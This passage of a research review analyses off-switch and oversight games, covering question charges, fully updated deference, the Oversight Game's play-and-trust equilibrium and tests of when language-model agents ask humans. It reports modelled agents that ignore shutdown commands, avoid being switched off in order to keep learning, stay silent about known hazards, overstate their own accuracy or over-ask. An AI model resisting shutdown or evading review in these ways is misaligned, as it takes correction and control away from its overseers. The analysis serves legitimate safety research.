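With σ = 4 and β = 2, the limit is 4, so an agent that expects the action to be worth 3 asks first. If the agent learns more and σ falls to 2, the limit drops to 1, and an agent that still expects 3 acts without asking, even though asking is free. Agrawal and colleagues also show that agents that would each defer on their own may not defer when they work together, if the value of their combined actions isn't the sum of the separate values.

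An agent may also ask and then ignore the reply. In Neth's second hotel example, where the assistant is 90% sure, deferring stops being worthwhile once the chance of a misleading reply exceeds about 1.2%. A reply might mislead because the user misheard the question, lied or didn't know what they wanted. At 2%, the assistant would still listen to the reply if asking were free, but it would book the hotel whatever the user said. A charge for asking would end this pointless exchange without making the assistant more willing to defer. A charge of 0.3 would also lower the 1.2% threshold to about 0.5%, because the question was worth only 0.5 before the charge.

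Neth adds that the original result holds only if the agent maximises its expected payoff and is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse even free information, because the information might mislead it.

People find it harder to judge a long plan than a single step, so Freedman and Gleave expect more mistakes as plans get longer. They suggest that the human should approve only plans in which the agent asks again before each small action. The number of questions then grows in proportion to the length of the task, which leads to their third variation, costly feedback. They describe a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. The robot would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but would be so annoying that it was practically useless.

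A charge for each question works against this remedy. Suppose the 10% risk in the running example comes from ten small steps, each with a 1% chance of doing harm worth −20. A single question about the whole plan avoids an expected loss of 2, so the agent asks it at a charge of 1. A question about one step avoids an expected loss of only 0.2, so at the same charge the agent asks about none of them. The smaller questions are worthwhile only if the designer charges less than 0.2 for each.

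Answering may also be costly for the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lets the human send the agent messages about their preferences and studies how the cost of those messages, which falls on the human rather than being a charge to the agent for asking, changes both sides' best strategies.

### Asking first and obeying an order to stop

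Freedman and Gleave point out that an agent charged for feedback will sometimes act without asking, which counts as incorrigible in the original game. But the agent still values what people tell it and shuts off if they explicitly tell it to. Probably nobody wants an agent that asks before every action, even though it is corrigible. An agent that skips some questions but still obeys may be more useful, though it is less clear whether to call it corrigible. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

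The charge affects the two kinds of behaviour differently. When a person steps in without being asked, the agent incurs no charge and only has to compare the value of stopping, which is 0, with its estimate of *U* given the objection. If the person never makes mistakes, the objection means that *U* is negative, so the agent stops however high the charge for asking is.

If the person does make mistakes, whether the agent obeys an objection depends on how confident it already was that the action was safe. When the person is wrong 10% of the time, an agent that thought there was a 10% chance of harm considers an objection equally likely to be correct or mistaken. Continuing is then worth 5 − 10 = −5, so the agent stops. An agent that thought the chance of harm was only 2% concludes that the objection is probably a mistake and raises its estimate to about 16%. Continuing is then worth about +5,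 so it ignores the order.

The lower estimate therefore stops the agent from asking when the charge is 1, and leads it to disobey this person whatever the charge. Removing the charge would fix only the first problem, since an agent that asks can still ignore the reply. If the estimate is wrong, people lose both chances to prevent the harm.

In the comments on the post, Gleave defends agents that ask only when they are unsure, provided their uncertainty is calibrated. One commenter disputes the remedy of asking about small steps, because a person could look at every bit that an agent sends over an internet connection and still have no idea what the message will do. One of the authors agrees and adds that nobody knows in general how large a step should be, since "make paperclips" could mean running a factory or bending one piece of wire.

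The commenter also argues that these games offer only "object-level" corrigibility, meaning that a user can correct the agent's beliefs about its goal but not how the agent forms them. On this view, human irrationality does little harm if the agent knows exactly how people go wrong, and the serious problem arises when the agent has a false model of people or of what they might want.

### What happens when the agent has learned enough?

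An agent that keeps learning about people becomes more certain of what they want. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this defeats the attempt to use uncertainty to make agents defer to people. In the article's example, an agent considers three possible goals and believes that people know which is right. When they reach for the off switch, it concludes that its current guess is wrong, so it has a reason to let them switch it off.

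But the agent does better to stay on, learn everything it can by watching people, and then pursue the goal itself. After that, it has no further reason to defer, and if it expects to reach that point, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their model, where the person's decision is the agent's only source of information. An agent with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to act.

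Making the agent believe that it can learn nothing from people's behaviour doesn't help, because it would then also learn nothing from someone reaching for the off switch. An agent with doubts that no observation could resolve acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible, which amounts to having a fixed goal.

The agent's silence does people no harm if it has learned the right goal, but it is a problem if the agent has become certain of the wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. It would accept a charge to ask about the colour, but it would never ask whether people want paperclips, because it has no doubt about that.

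A charge makes the agent stop asking sooner. In the running example, if asking is free and the person is reliable, the agent keeps asking until it is certain that the action is safe. With a charge of 1, it stops while it still estimates a 5% chance of harm. If it learns about this kind of action only from people's replies, its estimate then stops changing, even if it is wrong.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can produce false certainty. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the agent value the bad outcome at +54. The risky action then looks better than the safe one whatever the human says, so the agent takes it. Half of these faulty agents get the bad outcome, so 5% of all games lose 50, which is a loss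 of 2.5 per game when averaged over all games. Since no game can earn more than 2, the human loses on average with any strategy.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so it ignores the command. Programming the agent to obey makes the game worth 0.9 on average, but only if the agent can't find a way around the command.

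With a charge for questions, the faulty agent is also the first to stop asking. A correctly programmed agent would gain 0.5 by finding out whether the risky action is safe, so it would still ask at a charge of 0.3. The faulty agent believes no reply could change its choice, so the question is worth nothing to it and any charge will stop it from asking. A high charge removes the questions the agent values least, and these can include the ones that matter most because the agent is mistaken.

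One reply to Freedman and Gleave's post suggests having the agent consider many models of what people want, so that it never rules out the true one. The agent would then stay uncertain, and a strong enough objection could change its beliefs. Carey answers that no practical system can reason about all possible worlds and values, and that designers would have to get every shortcut right. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, proved that, under strict conditions, an agent of this kind shuts down when it should. The conditions include that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

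### When the person and the agent know different things

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption but kept a rational person, a shared payoff and no charge for asking. They found that the agent may still do best by acting without asking. Giving the person more information, or the agent less, can even make the agent ask less often.

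In one of their examples, a person wants an agent to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system, each equally likely. The agent has obtained some code for the job, which is equally likely to be type A or type B. Only the agent sees the type of code, and only the person can see the version. The agent can run the code, ask the person whether to run it, or do nothing for a payoff of 0. It cannot tell the person which type of code it has. Running the code has these payoffs:

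| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the person sees only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the agent to ask every time. The person says yes on version 2.0, which always gains 3. On version 1, the four possible payoffs add up to −3, so the person says no. Over the six equally likely cases, the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

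Now suppose the person can see the full version number. If the agent still asks every time, the person says yes on 1.1 and 2.0 and no on 1.0, for an average of 7/6. The two can do better if the agent runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. The person knows this plan, so when the agent asks, they can infer that the code is type B. The person then says no on 1.0, avoiding the loss of 5, and yes on 1.1 and 2.0, for an average of (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

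The better-informed person therefore receives fewer questions. By asking only about code B, the agent gives the person information they can now use. However, it also runs code A on version 1.1, causing a loss of 2 that the person would have prevented if they had known. Garber and colleagues found the same pattern even when the person draws no conclusions from being asked, so this hidden signalling doesn't fully explain it. More information makes new combinations of actions possible, and the best of these may involve more questions or fewer.

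If the person knows everything the agent knows, the agent can always ask without losing anything. If the agent knows everything the person knows, it never needs to ask. Letting the agent describe its information fully has the same effect as giving that information to the person. In the file example, the person could then make the right choice in all six cases, for an average of 10/6. But when communication is limited, allowing more of it can reduce asking. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which one more possible message changes the agent from always asking to almost never asking.

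They also caution that the plan with the highest payoff may not be the one people should want. The model's payoff may leave out some of what people care about, including being able to stop the agent.

Suppose each question in the file example reduces the agent's payoff by 1. If the person sees only the first digit, asking every time is now worth 0, asking only about code B is worth 1/3, and running all the code without asking is worth 1/2. The agent therefore never asks, and it accepts the loss of 5 when code B meets version 1.0. If the person sees the full version number, asking only about code B is still the best plan, worth 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6. Without the charge, the agent asks the better-informed person half as often as the other one. With the charge, it still asks the better-informed person in half of all cases but never asks the other one.

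## When is an agent's preference for acting alone also good for the human?

In the off-switch game, the person considers every proposal the agent makes. Real people may approve requests without reading them, especially when there are many. The lay summary of *The Oversight Game* starts from the problem that the human stops giving useful responses if an AI system asks too often. The paper, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati (2025, revised 2026), therefore treats the human as a second player, who also has to decide when oversight is worth the effort. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting alone cannot make the human worse off by doing so.

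### Two players and one reward

The game begins with a trained agent that its overseers can't retrain. At each step, the agent proposes an action, such as making a payment. Overman and Bayati add a layer that chooses whether to play (carry out the proposal) or ask. At the same time, without seeing that choice, the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
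|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The proposal goes ahead | The human decides what happens |

The human has control only when the agent asks and the human oversees. The human can then approve the proposal, replace it with another action, or shut the agent down for good. The game becomes the off-switch game if it lasts one step, the human always oversees, and the human can only approve the proposal or shut the agent down.

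Both players receive the same reward at each step:

*R* = −λ*V* − *c*ₐ*A* − *c*ₒ*O*.

Here *V* is 1 if the agent carries out an unsafe action, *A* is 1 if it asks, and *O* is 1 if the human oversees. Otherwise they are 0. The penalty for a violation is λ, the cost of asking is *c*ₐ, and the cost of overseeing is *c*ₒ. Because the players share the reward, the agent bears the cost of overseeing as well as the cost of asking. If both costs are 0.1, a question that the human reviews lowers the agent's reward by 0.2.

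A designer needs to know which actions are unsafe and how much effort oversight takes to define this reward, but not what the original agent learned to pursue. The method can therefore be used with an agent whose goals nobody fully understands. However, the reward doesn't include task completion, so in the results that follow, "good for the human" means only fewer violations and less oversight effort.

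The first version of the paper included a separate limit on the loss in task value. If each correction lowers the value of the task by at most ε, and the human never shuts the agent down, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on later rewards. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10 points, as much as the agent earned for reaching its goal in that version's test.

### Why the human cannot lose

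The proof relies on a type of game called a Markov potential game, in which both players share a single quantity called the potential. When one player changes strategy and the other doesn't, the change in that player's expected total reward equals the change in the potential. So if either the agent or the human gains by changing strategy alone, the potential rises too.

Each player's expected total reward then splits into two parts:

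agent's value = Φ + *U*ₐ, and human's value = Φ + *U*ₕ.

The potential Φ depends on both players' strategies. *U*ₐ depends only on what the human does, and *U*ₕ only on what the agent does, so neither player can change its own *U*.

Overman and Bayati also need their ask-burden assumption, that *U*ₕ doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. This means the human gets no separate benefit just because the agent asks.

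Suppose the agent switches from asking to playing in one state, the human's strategy stays the same, and the agent gains.

1. *U*ₐ depends only on the human's strategy, so it hasn't changed. The agent's whole gain must come from a rise in Φ.
2. The human's value changes by the rise in Φ plus the change in *U*ₕ.
3. The first of these is positive because the agent gained, and the second is at least zero by assumption. The human's value therefore can't fall.

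If the agent gains 2 and the human also saves 1 in effort that Φ doesn't include, the human gains 3. The same argument applies to any number of switches in a row, as long as each one benefits the agent.

The assumption fails if people learn something useful from being asked. A manager may want an agent's questions because they show what it is working on. If this information is worth 3 to the manager and the potential doesn't include it, the same switch from asking to acting alone makes the agent 2 better off but leaves the manager 1 worse off.

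With the shared reward, the theorem is true almost by definition. The agent's value and the human's value are the same number, so whatever raises one raises the other. The difficult part is writing a reward that describes what the human wants.

Overman and Bayati give another setup that satisfies the ask-burden assumption, in which the players' rewards differ. Asking carries no direct penalty for the agent, but each question lowers the human's reward, and oversight always shuts the agent down. Suppose the human oversees half the time, a question lowers their reward by 1, and the proposed action is worth 4 to the agent and 6 to the human, including everything that follows from it. By playing instead of asking, the agent avoids a 50% chance of shutdown and gains 2 on average. The human gains an average of 3 from the action and another 1 from avoiding the question.

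But this set-up also assumes that the action is worth at least as much to the human as to the agent, which rules out the agents that people have most reason to oversee. If the action is worth 4 to the agent and −10 to the human, the agent still gains 2 by playing, while the human loses 5 from the action and saves only 1.

### How much can their interests differ?

Two further results allow for small differences between the human's expected total and the agent's. If the two never differ by more than δ, any switch to acting alone that raises the agent's total by more than 2δ also raises the human's. With δ = 3, a switch that raises the agent's total by 7 raises the human's by at least 1, but one that raises the agent's by 5 could lower the human's by as much as 1.

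The other result concerns the reward at each step. If each player's reward stays within κ of a common one, a switch that benefits the agent can cost the human at most

4κ/(1 − γ).

This limit can be very loose. One of the paper's tests had κ = 0.5 and a penalty of 50 per violation. With γ = 0.99, the limit would be 200, so the human could lose as much reward as four violations would take away without contradicting the theorem. The agent behaved much better than that in the test, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

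### Learning to cross a field of lava

In the first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a grid efficiently and then put lava in its way. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal. When it oversaw a request, it replaced the agent's proposed move with a random one that avoided the lava. The penalty was 50 for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

The two players learned separately by policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely when it has led to more reward. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the intervention rate fell from about 50% to 28.2%. The agent learned to ask near lava, the human learned to oversee there, and the agent still reached its goal.

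In a variation, each player bore only its own penalty, which was 0.05 for the agent when it asked and 0.5 for the human when it oversaw. There were again no violations. The agent asked on about 40% of steps, but the human oversaw on only about 32%, so at least a fifth of the questions went without review. An agent has little reason to avoid wasted questions when its penalty is a tenth of the human's.

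### Learning when to ask about a smart lock

The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants carry out vague instructions with simulated tools such as email and payment services. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a map of about ten states, two of them risky on average. At a risky state, the outcome was safe if the agent asked and the human oversaw. Otherwise, a violation occurred with a probability of 70% to 95% and carried a penalty of 18 to 50. Asking and overseeing cost 3 each.

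In one scenario, a user tells an assistant to let everyone invited to a party into the house from 8 PM. The user hasn't said which emails count as invitations or when access should end, so the assistant may let in strangers or give guests permanent access.

| Strategy in this scenario | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Never ask, never oversee | −32 |
| Always ask, always oversee | −18 |
| Ask and oversee only at the two risky states | 10.5 to 12.6 |

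Overman and Bayati give about +21 for the selective strategy. That figure seems to include the cost of only one review and omit the 30% chance that the first review halts the task. The range in the table is based on the costs they use for the other two strategies, and the selective strategy still does much better than either.

Both players were separately fine-tuned versions of Qwen3, a language model with about 30 billion parameters. They were trained on 114 scenarios and tested on the other 30. The next table gives the average rates over ten runs.

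| | Start of training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks at risky states | about 85% | 99.2% |
| Human model oversees at risky states | about 85% | 99.8% |
| Agent asks at safe states | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Human model oversees at safe states | 40–50% | 2.7% |

The paper reports no violation rate for this experiment, but these figures put limits on it. At least 15% of risky decisions had neither a question nor a review at the start of training, and at most about 1% did afterward. The larger change was at the safe states, where the charge removed most of the needless questions without removing the useful ones.

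The conditions were favourable. The prompts told the agent to ask when an action was risky or the task was unclear, and told the human model to oversee in much the same circumstances. Both players used the same underlying model, so they probably had similar ideas of what was risky. The human model also only had to answer "oversee" for the simulation to make the outcome safe, without having to find the mistake itself.

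Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that overseeing AI agents is "neither easy, nor natural", and criticises OpenAI for assuring users that they are always in control because ChatGPT requests permission before consequential actions. A person who gets such a request still has to work out whether the action is safe, a step that Overman and Bayati's experiment skipped.

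### Playing and trusting is also an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that players who learn separately by policy gradient reach a Nash equilibrium in a Markov potential game. This result doesn't guarantee that the Oversight Game is safe, because some of its equilibria are unsafe.

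Consider a state where the proposal is certain to be unsafe and a review would prevent the harm. With the gridworld's numbers, the shared reward is:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **Agent asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

It is an equilibrium for the agent to ask and the human to oversee, and this is the better outcome, but it is also an equilibrium for the agent to play and the human to trust. If only the agent switches to asking, the human still trusts it, the unsafe action goes ahead, and the reward drops by another 0.1. The same happens if only the human switches to overseeing. A larger penalty doesn't remove the worse equilibrium, because it applies equally before and after either player switches alone.

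The problem extends to the whole game, where "always play, always trust" is an equilibrium whenever asking and overseeing both have positive costs, however many violations it causes. If the human trusts the agent everywhere, asking never changes what happens, so the agent does best by never asking. The human then can't affect anything by overseeing, and does best by never making the effort.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about switches from asking to playing. When the human always trusts, such a switch saves 0.1 and benefits both players. The theorem applies with the human's strategy held fixed, so it doesn't cover how this outcome compares with the −0.2 the players could have reached by both changing their strategies.

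Overman and Bayati don't discuss this equilibrium, and neither of their safety results excludes it. One result considers only pairs of strategies that never cause a violation. Among these, it picks the pair with the lowest oversight cost and shows that neither player gains by a change that keeps the game safe. The other shows that the pair with the highest possible reward is safe if

λ > (*c*ₐ + *c*ₒ) / ((1 − γ)η),

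where η is the smallest chance of a violation under any unsafe pair of strategies. With both costs at 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 50 is large enough if η is above 40%. Playing and trusting is neither safe nor the best available pair, so both results leave open whether training might end there.

Game theorists illustrate this problem with the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. *Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks Using a Given Sub-task Decomposition* (2023) notes that agents learning independently often settle on the hare, although both would do better with the stag. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* why a shared reward doesn't prevent this. A single planner choosing both players' moves would pick the best pair, but separate learners each choose without control over the other.

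### Why the experiments ended safely

The starting point probably explains why both experiments reached the good equilibrium. Suppose the human oversees a dangerous state with probability *q*. Asking reduces the agent's expected loss by 50*q* but incurs a charge of 0.1, so the agent gains by asking whenever *q* is above 0.2%. The same threshold applies to the human, with *q* as the agent's chance of asking. In the gridworld, the agent began by asking about half the time and the human by overseeing about half the time, so learning pushed both to do so more often near the lava.

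The margin was smaller with the tools. When the assistant decides how long the party guests' access lasts, a review avoids an expected loss of about 30. If the agent is charged 3 for asking, it gains from asking only when the human oversees more than about 10% of the time, and the language models began at about 85%.

If the players had started by almost always playing and trusting, training could have kept them there. The program chose a random action 10% of the time, so each player would still have asked or overseen at about 5% of risky states. That is below the threshold, so both would have learned to intervene even less. The paper describes its ten runs as "successful" and doesn't say whether there were other runs.

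A question therefore loses value in proportion to the chance that nobody reviews it. At a charge of 15, the agent in the party example would ask a human who reviewed every question, but not one who reviewed fewer than half of them. If people become less attentive, a charge that used to be reasonable can stop the agent from asking, which gives people even less reason to pay attention.

Random exploration could help in a very long run. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if another one pays more. In a game with two options each, this is the equilibrium where the players' losses from deviating alone have the larger product. If a review prevents an expected loss *H*, asking and overseeing is risk-dominant when

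(*H* − *c*ₐ)(*H* − *c*ₒ) > *c*ₐ*c*ₒ,

which simplifies to *H* > *c*ₐ + *c*ₒ. This is also the condition for the review to be worth its cost, so noise favours the better equilibrium here, unlike in many stag hunts. But the players may have to deviate together many times before they learn to stay there, and every failed attempt at a dangerous state adds another violation.

A designer could instead remove the bad equilibrium by letting the human stop an agent that plays. Overseeing such an agent would then change the payoff from −50 to −0.1, and the human would no longer gain by trusting. Overman and Bayati exclude such overrides, so a human in their game who sees the danger can't stop an agent that plays. They do this to model situations where forced intervention is too expensive or impossible, and to isolate what makes an agent ask voluntarily.

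Another remedy is to let the human see the question before deciding whether to review it. In the dangerous state, a human who has received a question oversees, because overseeing yields −0.2 and not overseeing yields −50.1. The agent can expect this, so it asks. This remedy depends on the human recognising that the state is dangerous.

### When only the agent knows about the danger

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies a game in which only the agent knows whether its proposal is good, and only the human knows what they want. The two still share a reward and choose between the same options, but an action in one round doesn't change the physical situation in the next.

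In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and the stack will probably fall. The operator can't see this from the floor and thinks there is a 30% chance that a grasp like this one is hazardous. To the operator, the grasp is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The robot doesn't know how much the operator minds an accident. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator has these values and a 50% chance that they would want the grasp even with the damaged bracket. Asking costs 100, and overseeing costs nothing.

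Suppose the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A question then tells them that the shelf is damaged, and they stop the grasp if they mind. The robot should ask about a hazardous grasp when

*b* > *c*ₐ / (*H* − *c*ₒ),

where *b* is the chance that the operator would object, and *H* is the harm to an operator who does. Here the threshold is 100/840, or about 12%. At *b* = 50%, asking avoids an expected loss of 420 at a cost of 100, for a gain of 320. If the shelf is sound, the robot shouldn't ask.

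This rule doesn't depend on the operator's initial estimate of the danger, because the operator becomes certain about the danger once the robot asks. If hazards are rarer, the arrangement is less valuable on average, but the robot should be just as willing to ask when it finds one.

If the operator doesn't take a question as a warning, however, they rely on their original estimate, under which the grasp is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. That is positive, so they would trust the robot even if it asked. The robot can expect this. Asking would cost 100 and change nothing, so the robot stays silent and carries out a grasp that it knows is dangerous.

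With these payoffs, the operator oversees only if they already think the chance of a hazard is above 430/1270, or about 34%. Below that, the robot never asks, no matter how sure it is of the danger or how likely the operator is to object. Tong calls this region a "slab" of avoidable harm. The same thing could happen to a non-technical chief executive whose coding agent finds a hidden bug in its own proposed change.

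Lowering the charge wouldn't fix the problem in this model. Even at a charge of 1, the robot gains nothing from a question that the operator ignores. The operator learns little from a question if the robot also asks about sound shelves. If it asked about every grasp, the operator's estimate would stay at 30% and they would approve them all. Tong suggests designing the interface so that questions are credible, or scarce enough to be informative.

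A charge can make the robot ask less often, but the robot already has a reason to avoid false alarms, because it shares the operator's reward and a false alarm may stop a grasp worth 430. A charge that is too high suppresses real warnings. At 500, the threshold for asking rises to about 60%, and a robot that is certain of the hazard but thinks the operator has only a 50% chance of objecting won't ask. An agent rewarded only for the number of items it picks would have no reason to warn anyone, whatever the charge.

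### Learning what a question means

Over many rounds, the operator can learn about the danger from accidents. In the warehouse example, the damaged shelf causes an immediate accident in 90% of grasps and a sound one never does, so the operator usually learns after a single grasp. Learning takes longer when the evidence is weaker. Suppose the operator starts with an estimate of 10%, and minor incidents follow 30% of hazardous grasps and 10% of safe ones. By Tong's formula, the operator needs between 10 and 17 grasps on average to reach the 34% threshold, and every one of those grasps is hazardous.

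The robot can speed this up by asking a question that it expects the operator to ignore. Such a question is useless in the one-round game, but in a longer game it can be worthwhile as a signal. Tong considers an operator who reacts one round late. The grasp goes ahead this time, but from the next round the operator knows that the shelf is hazardous and oversees. Asking is then better than never asking if *b* is above the earlier threshold divided by γ. With γ = 0.9, that is about 13% instead of 12%.

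An agent that considers only the current round would never send this signal, because within that round it brings a charge of 100 and no benefit. An agent that plans ahead still needs the operator to know that it asks only about hazards. Tong compares signalling only with never asking, and leaves open how an agent should best combine warnings with letting the operator learn from accidents.

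## Do language model agents ask less when asking is charged?

The language models in the Oversight Game learned to ask almost only at risky states, but their prompts included instructions on when to ask, and the simulation made every review succeed. Other researchers have tested models under harder conditions. Some state the cost of a question in the prompt and leave the model to act on it, while others subtract the cost from the reward during training. Only the second method is strictly a charge, because a model loses nothing by ignoring a number in its prompt.

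### Stating the cost in the prompt

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how sure eight language models had to be before they acted without asking. They used records of real human decisions, such as whether guests kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan and whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic. The model predicted the decision, then either acted on its prediction or asked a person to decide. Most prompts included a hint, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The hint indicated how accurate the model's prediction was likely to be, so the researchers could vary that accuracy and record how often the model asked.

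Every model asked less as the stated accuracy rose, but each had its own implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it handed over half of its cases. Under the one-line rule, a threshold of *p* is right if an error is 1/(1 − *p*) times as bad as a question. The last column of the table lists this ratio.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in questions, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
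| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means the model would hand over most cases even if the hint made its prediction certain. Neither size nor maker predicted the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

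These prompts didn't mention costs, so the thresholds are the models' defaults. If an error costs four times as much as a question, the right threshold is 75%. By that standard, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B ask too little even when asking isn't charged, and the other six models ask too much.

The researchers also removed the hint to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it asked. If a model asks about 20% of loan cases both without a hint and with one that implies 90% accuracy, it behaves as if it were 90% accurate. This implied accuracy was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Averaged over all cases, the models' implied accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their real accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%.

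Next, the researchers told two of the models that the penalty for acting on a wrong answer was four times the penalty for asking. They counted a choice as correct if the model asked when its accuracy was below 75% or acted when it was above. They also varied how much the models reasoned in writing before choosing.

| Correct choices | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
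| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Without extended thinking, Qwen3.5-9B barely responded to the cost of asking. Extended thinking without the cost didn't help either, because the model predicted more accurately but asked less. The model needed both the cost and enough reasoning to work out what the cost implied. GPT-5-mini made some use of the cost even at its lowest reasoning setting, which still allows some reasoning. The runs with extra reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so their results are less precise.

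### Teaching a model the arithmetic

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples in which the model reads the accuracy from the hint, multiplies the error rate by the cost ratio, and asks for human oversight when the result is above 1. If the accuracy is 91%, the error rate is 9%, so the model acts at a ratio of 4 (0.36) and asks at a ratio of 20 (1.8).

The model learned a general procedure. After training on three sets of decisions and six cost ratios from 2 to 50, it chose correctly in 100% of cases on nearly every test, including film recommendations, which it hadn't trained on.

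But the procedure needs an accuracy figure. When the researchers removed the hint, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 50, this does little harm because the threshold is 98%, so the model asks regardless of the figure it makes up. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, at the bottom of that range, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

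Deployed agents rarely get a hint that states their accuracy. Fine-tuning taught this model to weigh a known risk of error against a known charge for asking, but not to estimate the risk.

### Why the right charge fails when confidence is wrong

A designer can't reliably correct for an agent's wrong confidence by adjusting the charge. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some Wikipedia comments. A higher charge would reduce needless questions about loans but also needed ones about comments, and a lower charge would increase both.

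Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, put a limit on the damage. In his model, a small language model can hand its task to a larger one partway through writing an answer. The helper is not a person, but the decision has the same form. Let *B* be the true chance that the small model's answer will be right, given everything it has observed, and let *B̂* be its own estimate of that chance. If the small model uses the threshold at which acting and handing over cost the same, its average extra cost per decision is at most

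*L* × E|*B* − *B̂*|,

the error loss times the average size of its misjudgement.

With *L* = 4 and *c* = 1, as before, an agent that is 95% sure of an answer expects to lose 0.2 by acting, so it doesn't ask. If the answer has a 40% chance of being right, acting loses 2.4 on average, 1.4 more than the charge for asking. The limit here is 4 × 0.55 = 2.2.

Small misjudgements do much less harm. The earlier agent that overestimates itself by ten points chooses wrongly only when its true chance of success is between 65% and 75%, where asking and acting have nearly the same expected payoff. If that chance is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the agent loses an extra 0.02 per decision, far below the limit of 0.4. Most of the danger therefore comes from confident errors, which Shaikh calls the central failure mode of this kind of agent.

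Shaikh tested this in a simulation of 40,000 tasks, in which a small model that was right 60% of the time could hand tasks to a large one that was right 90% of the time. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.15 for handing over a task. He then made some of the small model's wrong answers look as confident as its right ones. When this applied to 30% of the wrong answers, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the agent needed more help.

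A rough calculation shows how much calibration could recover. In every 100 tasks, the small model gets 40 wrong, and 12 of those wrong answers now look right. Adding the 60 right answers gives 72 that look right, and 83% of them are right. To catch the 12, the agent would have to hand over all 72 to the large model. That isn't worth doing at these charges, because acting loses 0.17 per task and handing over loses 0.25, including the chance that the large model is wrong.

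If the penalty for a wrong answer were 4, acting would lose 0.67 on average and handing over would lose 0.55. An agent that knew its chance of being right was 83% would then hand over all 72 tasks. An agent that believed its chance was 99% would expect to lose only 0.04 by acting, so it would act. Better calibration would correct the second agent's decision, but picking out the 12 bad answers takes better evidence. As Shaikh notes, an agent can be calibrated on average while ignoring information that would separate its good answers from its bad ones.

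### Agents that don't notice what is missing

An agent may also fail to realise there is anything to ask. Trinh and colleagues built 300 tasks for HiL-Bench to test for this, half of them coding tasks and half database queries. Human annotators planted three to five gaps in most tasks. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Another is a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

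The agent can question a simulated human, which supplies a missing fact only if the agent asks about that fact specifically. The agent needs every missing fact to pass a task. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

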